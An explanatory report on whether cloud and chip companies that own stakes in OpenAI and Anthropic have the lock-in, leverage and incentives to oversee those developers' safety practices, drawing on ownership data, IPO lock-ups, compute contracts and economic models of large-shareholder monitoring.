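# Compute and Cloud Providers as Shareholder Overseers of Frontier AI Developers

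## The companies, their compute suppliers, and the argument for supplier oversight

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the largest. Both get most of their computing power from other companies. Several of those suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, have also bought shares in the developers.

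One argument about AI safety starts from this double role. An investor who can sell at any moment has little reason to spend effort on improving a company. A supplier with tens of billions of dollars invested in a developer may find it much harder to withdraw, so it may instead press for changes, including in how the developer finds and limits the dangers of its models. A handful of cloud and chip companies would then oversee AI safety from the inside, in addition to any government oversight. It is an open question whether they do this now or ever will.

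### What a developer buys

Developers use computing power, or "compute", to train models and to run them. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. Running the finished model to produce an answer each time somebody uses it is called inference. Both require chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own chips.

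A compute provider is a company that supplies such chips or the data-centre capacity to run them. A cloud provider is a compute provider that rents out this capacity over a network. The three largest cloud providers are Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (through Azure) and Google.

The fullest public account of these companies' dealings with each other is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. The agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff read internal documents that ran up to September 2024. The staff stress that chips are only part of what a developer buys. A developer splits one training job across many chips, which must exchange results quickly, so the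 provider has to install specialised networks within and between its data centres. The provider also needs cooling and a large supply of electricity.

Compute is expensive and often scarce. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in the following two years. Developers therefore reserve capacity long in advance through purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a set amount of compute over several years. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The company explained that "the availability of compute" would be the main limit on meeting future demand.

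### Why suppliers paid for shares partly with computing capacity

A young developer needs a great deal of compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. A cloud provider has compute, or can build it, and wants customers. The provider can invest in the developer, which promises in return to spend much of the money on the provider's cloud.

Suppose a provider buys $4 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer commits $3 billion of that money to renting the provider's servers. Over the next few years, the $3 billion returns to the provider as cloud revenue. The provider has then given up $1 billion in cash, plus the cost of building and running the servers, for $4 billion of shares. If the developer goes bankrupt, the shares may be worth nothing, but the provider can still rent the servers to someone else.

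FTC staff call this "circular spending", and they found one provider reasoning this way. In internal documents, it described the downside as limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. Another provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. The staff concluded from the documents that more than one company saw its investment and its cloud contract as linked, although at least one of the companies had claimed publicly that the two were separate and negotiated by different teams. The internal documents are probably the better guide to the companies' motives.

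Providers had other reasons too. They could sell the developer's models to their own cloud customers, learn how to build such models themselves, and have a demanding user test their chips. One provider valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need in later years. The developers got discounts and engineering help, and Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI.

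Microsoft at first traded compute for a share of OpenAI's profits, according to Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026). More recent rounds have also involved ordinary equity, but the investments are still linked to compute. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that Amazon would invest $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment company SoftBank another $30 billion. On the same day OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing contract with AWS and arranged to use a large block of new Nvidia systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

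### Who supplies and who owns the two developers

A provider's stake is its ownership interest in a developer, which may be held as shares or as convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon built much of its stake in Anthropic with convertible notes and has since exchanged some of them for shares.

OpenAI has worked with Microsoft since 2019 and now also buys capacity from AWS and others. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of the company (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026), and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26 per cent. The Foundation controls OpenAI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank hold smaller stakes.

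Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers are Google and Amazon, followed by Microsoft. It also leases equipment in a deal connected with the chip company Broadcom and has agreements with the chip designer AMD and with Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its amended prospectus put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Microsoft is also an investor and that Nvidia and AMD bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

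Besides owning shares in Anthropic and supplying its compute, Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Those sales made up 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also all develop AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warned investors that because the three companies have so many roles, their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

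### Safety practices and oversight

Safety practices are the steps a developer takes to find and limit the dangers of its models, including testing, security against theft, release decisions, and incident reporting.

To test a new model before release, the developer's staff or outside specialists might put it in a sealed-off computer system, give it a task it cannot finish with the tools it has, and record whether it tries to break out. They would repeat the test many times, because a model may behave well in one run and badly in the next. If the tests show that the model is very good at finding flaws in other companies' software, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders, the developer can then sell it to everyone, offer it only to organisations that defend computer networks, add safeguards and test again, or keep it in-house. Each delay costs revenue and may let a rival get ahead.

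Overseeing these practices means watching what the developer does and having the power to correct it. An overseer of the test just described would find out that the developer had cut the number of runs from a thousand to ten, and could get the other 990 done before the model went on sale. It would need both abilities, because without the power it could only watch, and without the knowledge it could not tell when to use the power.

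Influence is weaker than oversight. A provider has influence if the developer takes its wishes into account, even if the developer can ignore them. FTC staff found that at least one of the partnerships let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. This gives the provider a way to influence the developer, but whether it amounts to more than that depends on what happens when the developer disagrees with the advice.

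A party that controls a company makes its decisions or chooses the people who make them, as the OpenAI Foundation does by appointing OpenAI's board. Oversight requires much less. A bank that lends to a builder can inspect the site and withhold the next instalment until the builder repairs a cracked foundation, without running the building firm. The argument about compute providers concerns oversight of this kind. It does not require that Microsoft or Amazon be able to dictate a release date, only that they be able to find out about a serious lapse and get it corrected.

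### Exit, voice and loyalty

The idea that owners who cannot leave will speak up goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which studied what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Hirschman's later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. An organisation can learn from people's complaints what is wrong, and not only that something is wrong, as it would if they simply left.

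Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit weakens voice, and he illustrates it with a public school in decline. The parents who care most about teaching, and can afford the fees, notice first and move their children to a private school. Losing pupils gives the public school no financial incentive to improve, and it has also lost the parents who could have explained exactly where it was failing. Those who remain may see the decline as clearly but lack the money to leave. If there had been no private school nearby, the most demanding parents would have had to stay and would have pressed the school to improve. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly could be preferable to competition in such cases.

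Loyalty, the last word of the title, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to try voice. A party is locked in, by contrast, when leaving would be worse for it than staying dissatisfied. A parent who stays out of affection for the school is loyal, while one who stays because the fees elsewhere are too high is locked in. The argument about compute providers depends on lock-in and does not require loyalty.

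Hirschman acknowledged that exit and voice can work together. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, the economist described how growing emigration in 1989 drove people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change. A credible threat to leave can also make a complaint more forceful. This creates a tension within the theory, because a party that cannot leave has more reason to complain but less leverage. Critics have added that people who stay may keep quiet. Researchers who study employees found this common enough to name, using terms such as "neglect" and "toleration".

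For a compute provider, exit can mean selling its stake, ceasing to supply compute, or both. Voice covers every attempt to change the developer's conduct from inside the relationship, such as a vote, a board seat, a contractual right, or a private call to the chief executive.

### The argument in six premises

With these terms the case for supplier oversight comes down to six premises.

1. A few compute providers hold large stakes in frontier AI developers.
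2. Leaving is costly for those providers, whether they would leave by selling the stake or by ending the supply of compute.
3. Large holders who cannot leave cheaply speak up when they are unhappy with a company's conduct.
4. Compute providers would speak up for safer practice, and not for something else they might want from a developer, such as earlier releases or more cloud spending.
5. They have the rights, the leverage and the information to be heard on safety.
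6. The developer would change its conduct in response.

The conclusion is that compute providers will come to oversee the safety practices of the developers they part-own.

The argument fails if any one of the premises fails. For example, a provider that is locked in, well informed and powerful does nothing for safety if it wants a faster launch, and a provider that wants more testing achieves little if it learns of a skipped test from the newspapers. Arguments like this are also weaker than they seem, because the doubts about each premise compound. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give all six together only about a 26 per cent chance (0.8^6). However, the premises are surely not independent. A larger stake is usually harder to sell, for instance, so evidence for the first premise lends some support to the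 second, and the true figure could be higher.

If a premise is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. A provider might oversee a developer's safety practices for reasons unrelated to lock-in, for example because it sells the developer's models to its own customers and would share the blame for an accident.

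## How hard it is for a provider to leave

Microsoft could sell its OpenAI shares and keep renting servers to the company, or stop renting out the servers and keep the shares. These steps have different costs, and a provider may be free to take only one. Amazon, for instance, cannot sell its Anthropic shares for at least six months after the listing, but it could find other customers for many of its servers while computing capacity is scarce.

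### The stakes and the contracts tied to them

Premise 1, that a few compute providers hold large stakes, is the easiest of the six to check. Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27 per cent in October 2025 to 25 per cent in June 2026 and 24 per cent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft has not explained the fall, but it may not have sold any shares. When a company issues shares to new investors, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage, though their stakes may be worth more. Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) notes that Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, mostly from this kind of dilution. By then Microsoft had paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency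 With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) put the value of the stake at about $135 billion in October 2025.

Amazon holds convertible notes in Anthropic as well as shares. If it converted every note, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8 per cent of the company instead of 14.7 per cent, Asianet Newsable reported from the amended filing of 17 November. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 per cent, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. The cap is presumably based on a different count of shares, since Amazon's stake is already above it. The remaining notes gain or lose nearly as much as shares would when Anthropic's share price moves, because they convert at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Infobae, and Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83.

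Nvidia and Microsoft have smaller holdings in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* describes a November 2025 deal in which Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, some of it on Nvidia systems. Nvidia then bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale alongside the listing. It is unclear whether that purchase fulfilled its earlier promise or was in addition to it.

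The table values the large Anthropic stakes at the $83 offer price and the newer investments at what the provider paid or promised.

| Provider and developer | Stake | Value | What the developer has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% | $135 billion in October 2025, when it was 27% | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Smaller holding | $50 billion promised | $138 billion of AWS services |
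| Nvidia in OpenAI | Smaller holding | $30 billion promised | A large block of Nvidia systems |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7% (23.8% with all notes) | $159 billion ($289 billion) | At least $110 billion of AWS services to April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | $149 billion | $121 billion of Google Cloud services to 2033, and $125–150 billion of Google's chips from 2028 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Under 5% | $5 billion promised | $31.4 billion of Azure services to May 2033 |
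| Nvidia in Anthropic | Under 5% | At least $10 billion | Azure capacity that runs partly on Nvidia systems |

Nobody outside Anthropic can reliably total its purchase commitments. The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft prospectus in September. Anthropic blacked out the total in the public version, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported. Fortune estimated $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion. MarketWatch's total of $807 billion includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen. The table uses the November filing for Amazon and Google and the September draft for Microsoft.

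### What it would take for Amazon to sell

Amazon owns 1.92 billion Anthropic shares. Anthropic's base offering, the largest on record, consisted of 980 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. To sell its whole holding, Amazon would have to find buyers for nearly twice that many shares.

The first days of trading give a rough idea of how the market might react if a provider sold its shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened on 20 November, the day after the listing, because investors feared that employees and directors would sell. Those insiders could sell about 315 million shares, a sixth of what Amazon owns. However, technology shares were also falling across Asia and the United States, so the fear of insider selling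 probably explains only part of the drop.

Suppose Amazon sold a quarter of its shares, 480 million, and the price fell by 10 per cent, from $83 to $74.70. Amazon would receive about $36 billion, $4 billion less than the shares were worth before. Its remaining 1.44 billion shares would lose $12 billion in value, and its unconverted notes, which represent another 1.56 billion shares, would lose $13 billion. In total, Amazon would lose $29 billion in value to raise $36 billion in cash. The 10 per cent fall is an assumption, and the price might recover within months if it fell because too many shares came up for sale at once. Still, a very large owner, unlike a small one, bears most of the damage from its own selling.

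Amazon's accounts already include much of the profit it would make by selling its Anthropic stake. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mainly from Anthropic, and total net income of $62.6 billion. A sale would therefore mostly turn a paper profit into cash. At the end of June, Amazon valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at $92.5 billion and its notes at $97.9 billion, according to INDmoney (2026), or about $55 for each of the 3.48 billion shares. If it sold above that price, it would report a further gain and owe tax on most of the proceeds, because it paid only $13 billion for the stake by Anthropic's count, or $18 billion by Amazon's, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

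Keeping the shares also has drawbacks. In the year to September, Amazon's spending on data centres exceeded the cash its business brought in by $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Selling the Anthropic holding at $83 a share would cover nearly four years of such shortfalls. Keeping it also makes Amazon's finances more erratic, and a finance director might well want to reduce that volatility. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day and fell to $80.01 the following Tuesday, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). That fall cut the value of Amazon's holding by $67 billion, more than twice the $28.1 billion that Amazon's operations earned in the third quarter.

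Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes up only about 5 per cent of Amazon's own market value, or 9 to 10 per cent with the notes, and Google's makes up about 4 per cent of Alphabet's. Either company could survive losing its whole investment, but both are locked in because a quick sale would be expensive.

The market could absorb Nvidia's Anthropic shares far more easily than Amazon's. Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares at $83 each, which comes to about 120 million shares, or under 1 per cent of the company. Premise 2 is therefore weak for Nvidia's Anthropic stake.

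Microsoft has no quick way to sell its whole 24 per cent stake in OpenAI, because the shares do not trade on any exchange. It could sell a small part privately, but selling everything would require private buyers with perhaps $135 billion or more to spend. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together promised $110 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, and most investors able to invest such sums already own shares in the company.

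### How far the listing opens the way out

The difficulty of leaving may be temporary. Amazon and Google held shares in a private company until November 2026, when it went public. Their non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so the buyer has no reason to demand a discount for the missing vote.

For now, a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, prevents the sale of most of the shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that certain holders of more than 0.5 per cent must wait up to 365 days, although they may sell some shares earlier. Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon must hold its shares for six months to a year. The lock-up does not cover the shares from the private sale, but securities law restricts their resale.

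Smaller holders may sell sooner. Up to 303 million shares become eligible for sale on 15 December 2026, and about 1 billion more by early February. Up to 1.7 billion follow after Anthropic publishes its annual results, and about 3 billion more by 17 May 2027. The first such release at SpaceX, the year's second-largest listing, more than doubled its publicly traded shares, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

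These releases could bring the number of tradable Anthropic shares to more than 7 billion by mid-May. That would make it easier for Amazon to sell, because its holding would equal about a quarter of the tradable shares, whereas today it is nearly twice as large as the base offering. But Amazon would also be competing for buyers with thousands of employees and early investors, who paid an average of $11.49 a share and could sell at a large profit.

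OpenAI is further from listing than Anthropic. It has filed confidentially but postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If OpenAI's banks insist on a lock-up like Anthropic's, Microsoft may be unable to sell freely before 2028.

By the end of 2027, Amazon and Google will probably be able to sell their stakes gradually, over a year or more. Whether this defeats premise 2 depends on why a provider wants to leave. If it simply wants less money tied up in AI, a slow sale would be enough, and a provider that plans to be gone in two years has less reason to put effort into overseeing the developer's conduct. A slow sale is much less useful to a provider that has just discovered a dangerous lapse in testing and wants to sell before the public learns of it.

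US insider trading law could also stop such a provider from selling, because it can bar a shareholder from trading on important information that the company gave it in confidence. Anthropic takes care over this with its own staff. After two initial windows, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first one. If Amazon learned about a hidden safety failure through its work with Anthropic, it would probably have to keep its shares until the news came out, and by then the price would have fallen. A public listing therefore does little for an owner in the situation where speaking up would matter most for safety.

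An owner can also hedge, which means keeping its shares while getting rid of the risk. It might buy put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so that the seller of the options bears any loss below that price. A fully hedged Amazon would still own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic but would have little financial reason to care how Anthropic behaved. No public report shows Amazon, Google or Microsoft hedging its stake in this way, and lock-up agreements commonly forbid it. Stakes this large are also hard to hedge, because a bank that sold Amazon the options would normally cover itself by borrowing Anthropic shares and selling them, and it would face the same shortage of buyers. Owning shares in both developers, as Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft do, is a cheaper but partial hedge, because customers who leave one developer often go to the other.

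### What a provider loses by ending supply

Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of its sales. In the year to June it took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI, most of its AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45 per cent, of the $625 billion that business customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

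Microsoft would keep some of this income if it stopped renting servers to OpenAI. Part of the $10 billion is a share of OpenAI's revenue, which OpenAI must keep paying until 2030, up to a cap, even though it is now free to use other clouds. Microsoft does not publish how large that part is. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January that Azure would grow faster if it had more capacity, and the company has been rationing its chips, giving its own products priority. While this shortage lasts, Microsoft could replace a good part of the lost rent by renting the freed servers to others. A promise of $250 billion would be harder to replace, and the shortage may not last as long as the servers do.

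Microsoft also needs OpenAI less than it used to. Under an April 2026 agreement, it keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. It has also begun to release its own models, including a reasoning model trained without any OpenAI output. A break with OpenAI three years ago would have left Microsoft with few AI products to sell, but today it would still have its own models and Claude.

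For Amazon and Google, Anthropic's contracts are a smaller part of a bigger business. Spread evenly over ten years, the $110 billion commitment brings Amazon $11 billion a year, about 6 per cent of AWS's current revenue. Google's $121 billion is roughly $17 billion a year, or 14 per cent of Google Cloud's current revenue. If they left, both would also lose their cut from selling Claude to their own cloud customers. Amazon built a campus of data centres called Rainier solely for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI has made large commitments to use the same type of Amazon chip, so at least one other customer could take over much of the campus.

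If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it may lose more on its stake than on the contract. If the share price fell by 10 per cent from $83, Amazon would lose $16 billion on its shares, more than the contract brings in over a year, and another $13 billion on its notes. Amazon therefore has a strong reason not to damage Anthropic by withdrawing its servers while it cannot sell its stake, but it would lose much less by withdrawing them after a sale.

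A provider can also withdraw gradually. According to press accounts of the leaked prospectus, summarised in RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly see it as a competitor. A provider can refuse to sell more capacity without breaking a contract, and it loses little revenue if other customers are waiting. It also has some room to hold back investment it has not yet paid. Google promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026, but Fortune reported that $30 billion of that depends on milestones. Amazon has an option to invest another $20 billion but no obligation to do so.

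### Whether the commitments bind the developer more

Under its contract with AWS, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Similar payment terms apply to Google, and Microsoft's contract has a similar limit on cancellation. About 80 per cent of the $518 billion in the September draft was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA. Most of the rest, up to $84.5 billion, was for capacity from xAI under agreements that are largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

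The burden is also heavier for Anthropic than for its suppliers. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver all the contracted capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Its revenue would have to grow by about half to cover these deals alone.

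Much less is public about when a provider may stop supplying compute. The lease deal connected with Broadcom binds both sides unless one of them defaults. The published terms of the cloud contracts mainly cover what Anthropic owes. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its compute, which suggests they have some freedom to do so, although companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus. If Amazon switched off the servers, it would presumably be in material breach, and Anthropic would be released from the rest of the $110 billion.

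Purchase commitments are therefore poor evidence that a provider cannot leave, because they lock in the customer. The provider is tied by the money it spends before the customer pays, on land, buildings and chips, and increasingly on credit to the developer. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing, in portions of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, and Google may provide $20 billion. If Anthropic could no longer pay, Amazon would be left with half-empty data centres, an unpaid bill and 1.9 billion shares in an insolvent company.

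## When a large shareholder speaks up instead of selling

According to premise 3, large shareholders who cannot easily sell their shares will speak up when they are unhappy. Economists have mostly studied ordinary investors, such as pension funds, that own shares in a company and do no other business with it. Their models show how much oversight to expect from Amazon or Google as shareholders, leaving aside what either company gains or loses as a supplier.

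### What an investor gets for speaking up

Speaking up takes time and money. The investor has to find out what is wrong, work out a remedy and persuade the managers, and it may have to hire lawyers and campaign to replace directors. If it succeeds, the whole company becomes more valuable, but the investor receives only its own share of the gain. It therefore has a financial reason to speak up only if

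p × a × G > c

where p is the chance that speaking up works, a is the fraction of the company the investor owns, G is the gain in the company's value if it works, and c is the cost to the investor. Edmans and Holderness (2017), in *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, build their models on a simpler version of this condition in which success is certain.

Suppose fixing a problem at a company would add $500 million to its value, and a $10 million campaign has a 20 per cent chance of getting it fixed. The expected gain to all shareholders together is $100 million, ten times the cost. An investor with 1 per cent of the shares can expect only $1 million of that, so it keeps quiet. The campaign breaks even for an investor with 10 per cent, and one with 14 per cent can expect $14 million, or $4 million after paying for the campaign.

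If a hundred investors each own 1 per cent, nobody campaigns, although they would all be better off if somebody did. They could split the cost at $100,000 each, but each would do better by letting the other 99 pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Having a large shareholder reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 14 per cent investor would refuse to run a $20 million campaign, even though it would be worth $100 million to the shareholders as a group.

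Two large shareholders can also free-ride on each other. If each owns 14 per cent, each expects to gain $4 million if it campaigns and $14 million if the other does, so both may wait. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic.

Edmans and Holderness point out that a shareholder's gain from a remedy depends on the percentage it owns when the remedy adds a fixed sum to the company's value, as stopping a wasteful project would. When the remedy raises the value by some proportion, as a better strategy might, the gain depends on the dollar value of the stake. Nvidia's $10 billion of Anthropic shares are a tiny fraction of the company, but a 1 per cent rise in their price would earn Nvidia $100 million. If a campaign to achieve that rise cost $10 million and had a 20 per cent chance of success, Nvidia's expected gain would be $20 million before the cost of the campaign.

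Nvidia would still have to get Anthropic's managers to listen. In the model in *Liquidity and Governance* (Back, Li and Ljungqvist, 2013), a shareholder intervenes only if its stake is large enough both to repay the cost and to influence the decision. Researchers disagree on how large a stake gives that influence. Edmans and Holderness cite one model that requires half the shares and a conjecture that 20 per cent often gives effective control. An investor below the threshold has almost no chance of influencing the decision (p is close to zero), so it gains almost nothing by speaking up, however valuable the repair would be.

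### How easy selling weakens the reason to speak

An owner of traded shares can also sell them. Bhide (1993) argued in *The Hidden Costs of Stock-Market Liquidity* that a liquid market, where investors can sell many shares quickly without moving the price much, discourages shareholders from monitoring because those who are unhappy can sell at little cost. The law professor John Coffee had made a similar argument in 1991. Bhide thought US policy had favoured liquid markets over active investors, and that this explained why so many US companies had widely scattered shareholders.

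Selling is tempting because buyers do not know why the owner is selling. Suppose the company with the fault has a billion shares, each worth $10 if nobody speaks up and an average of $10.10 if the 14 per cent holder does. Buyers expect this holder to speak up, so they pay $10.08. If it secretly decides not to, it makes 8 cents on every share it sells before anyone notices. If it can sell only 40 million shares that way, it makes $3.2 million, less than the $4 million it expects from campaigning, so it campaigns. In a more liquid market, it might sell all 140 million shares, make $11.2 million, and leave the fault unrepaired.

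This works only if the holder can hide its sale among those of investors selling for other reasons, such as a need for cash. If buyers knew the 14 per cent holder was selling, they would pay only $10. Amazon could hardly sell its Anthropic stake unnoticed, so it has less to gain from selling quietly than a fund with a small holding.

However, a liquid market also makes it easier to buy. Maug (1998) argued in *Large shareholders as monitors* that this gives investors a reason to monitor. An investor with 8 per cent of the same company would gain $8 million from a campaign that costs $10 million, so nobody expects it to act, and the shares trade at $10.02. If it can quietly buy another 40 million shares at that price before it starts, it gains another 8 cents on each, or $3.2 million, and finishes $1.2 million ahead. Doing nothing and selling 40 million shares would earn it only $0.8 million.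 The investor therefore speaks up, which it would not have done if it had been unable to trade.

Kahn and Winton (1998), in *Ownership structure, speculation, and shareholder intervention*, likewise found that the chance to trade on private knowledge can either encourage or discourage intervention. In the survey's version of these models, the result depends on what the market expects, because an investor makes more from trading when its actions are a surprise. Liquidity therefore encourages intervention by holders who had little reason to intervene, usually the smaller ones, and discourages it among large holders whom the market expected to act.

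Maug nevertheless concluded that liquidity is good for corporate control overall. Back and colleagues objected that this conclusion depends on how Maug's investor acquires its shares. The investor starts with none and must buy them openly from sellers who know its plans and charge for the expected improvement. It therefore buys only a small stake, and with a small stake liquidity can only help. Back and colleagues let the investor trade continuously and found that, whatever the size of its stake, it may quietly sell its shares instead of intervening if other investors happen to buy and keep the price up. Mello and Repullo (1999), in *The Trade-Off Between Liquidity and Control Revisited*, also found cases in which more liquidity makes intervention less likely, once intervening requires a majority.

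The field evidence is mixed as well. Back and colleagues found that US shareholders became more active when their shares became harder to trade, while UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the role of large shareholders in monitoring corporate performance?* describes a study in which large shareholders monitored more after shares became easier to trade.

Bhide's argument seems to fit Amazon and Google better than Maug's does. The two companies built their stakes in Anthropic while it was private, so they did not need a liquid market to acquire them. The cap on Amazon's ownership also limits how many more shares it can buy before speaking up. If Anthropic's shares become easier to sell over the next two years, both companies will probably have somewhat less reason to speak up.

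### The threat to sell

A shareholder can also influence managers by being ready to sell. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) models a large shareholder who knows more than the market about how well the managers are doing. If it sells, other investors suspect bad news and the price falls. Managers who own shares, or whose pay depends on the share price, then lose money.

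A chief executive might own 2 million shares and plan to sell them within the year. Skipping a tedious repair would save the executive effort worth $1 million but make each share worth $1 less in the long run. If outsiders discover the problem only after the executive has sold, the executive loses nothing by skipping the repair. But if a well-informed shareholder would notice at once and sell, and the price would fall by 60 cents, skipping the repair would lose the executive $1.2 million, which is more than the effort saved, so the executive does the repair. This works even if the shareholder has no vote and never talks to the executive, as long as it knows more than the market and is free to sell.

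When a threat to sell works, the shareholder rarely has to carry it out, so the number of sales is a poor measure of the shareholder's influence. *Governance through Threats of Intervention and Exit* extends this to speaking up. In its model, shareholders who can discipline managers by threatening either to intervene or to sell seldom need to do either. If Amazon and Anthropic never clash in public, Anthropic's managers may be anticipating Amazon's objections, the two companies may be settling their disagreements privately, or Amazon may be exercising no oversight at all.

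Several large shareholders can make a stronger threat to sell than one can. Edmans and Manso note in *Governance Through Trading and Intervention* that 70 per cent of 1,240 US companies in 2001 had at least two shareholders with 5 per cent or more. Each has less reason to pay for a campaign than a single owner of all their shares would. But a single owner who learns bad news sells slowly to keep the price up, while several owners compete to sell first, so the price falls further and managers have more to fear. Amazon and Google also have less reason to speak up because they share the gains, but neither can threaten a quick sale while the lock-up lasts.

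In these models, an informed owner who could sell but keeps its shares gives other investors a reason to think well of the company, which supports the share price and rewards good managers. The lock-up also weakens this effect, because investors can learn little from Amazon keeping shares it is not allowed to sell.

The threat to sell does not always improve managers' behaviour. Edmans and Holderness, explaining a result by Admati and Pfleiderer, describe a case where everyone can see that a manager did some costly work but only the large shareholder knows how much it was worth. If it was worth little, the shareholder sells and the price falls, so a manager who expects this may not do the work. Safety testing may be like this, since outsiders can count a developer's tests more easily than they can judge their value.

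### Why a locked-in owner may keep quiet

A locked-in owner cannot sell at a profit and leave the fault unrepaired, but it also loses the threat of selling. In the earlier example, the 14 per cent holder could sell only 40 million shares unnoticed and chose to campaign. Now suppose it cannot sell any, and its chance of success falls from 20 to 10 per cent because the managers no longer fear a sale. Its expected gain is $7 million, less than the $10 million cost of campaigning, so it does nothing. It would need about a 14 per cent chance of success to break even.

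How far p falls depends on how much the managers feared a sale to begin with. It may even rise, because managers cannot wait for a locked-in owner to lose patience and leave, and they may share more confidential information with an owner who cannot trade on it. But being locked in does not by itself mean that an owner will speak up. The owner also needs some other way to get the managers to listen, such as a vote, a right to block certain decisions, or control over money or computing power that the company needs.

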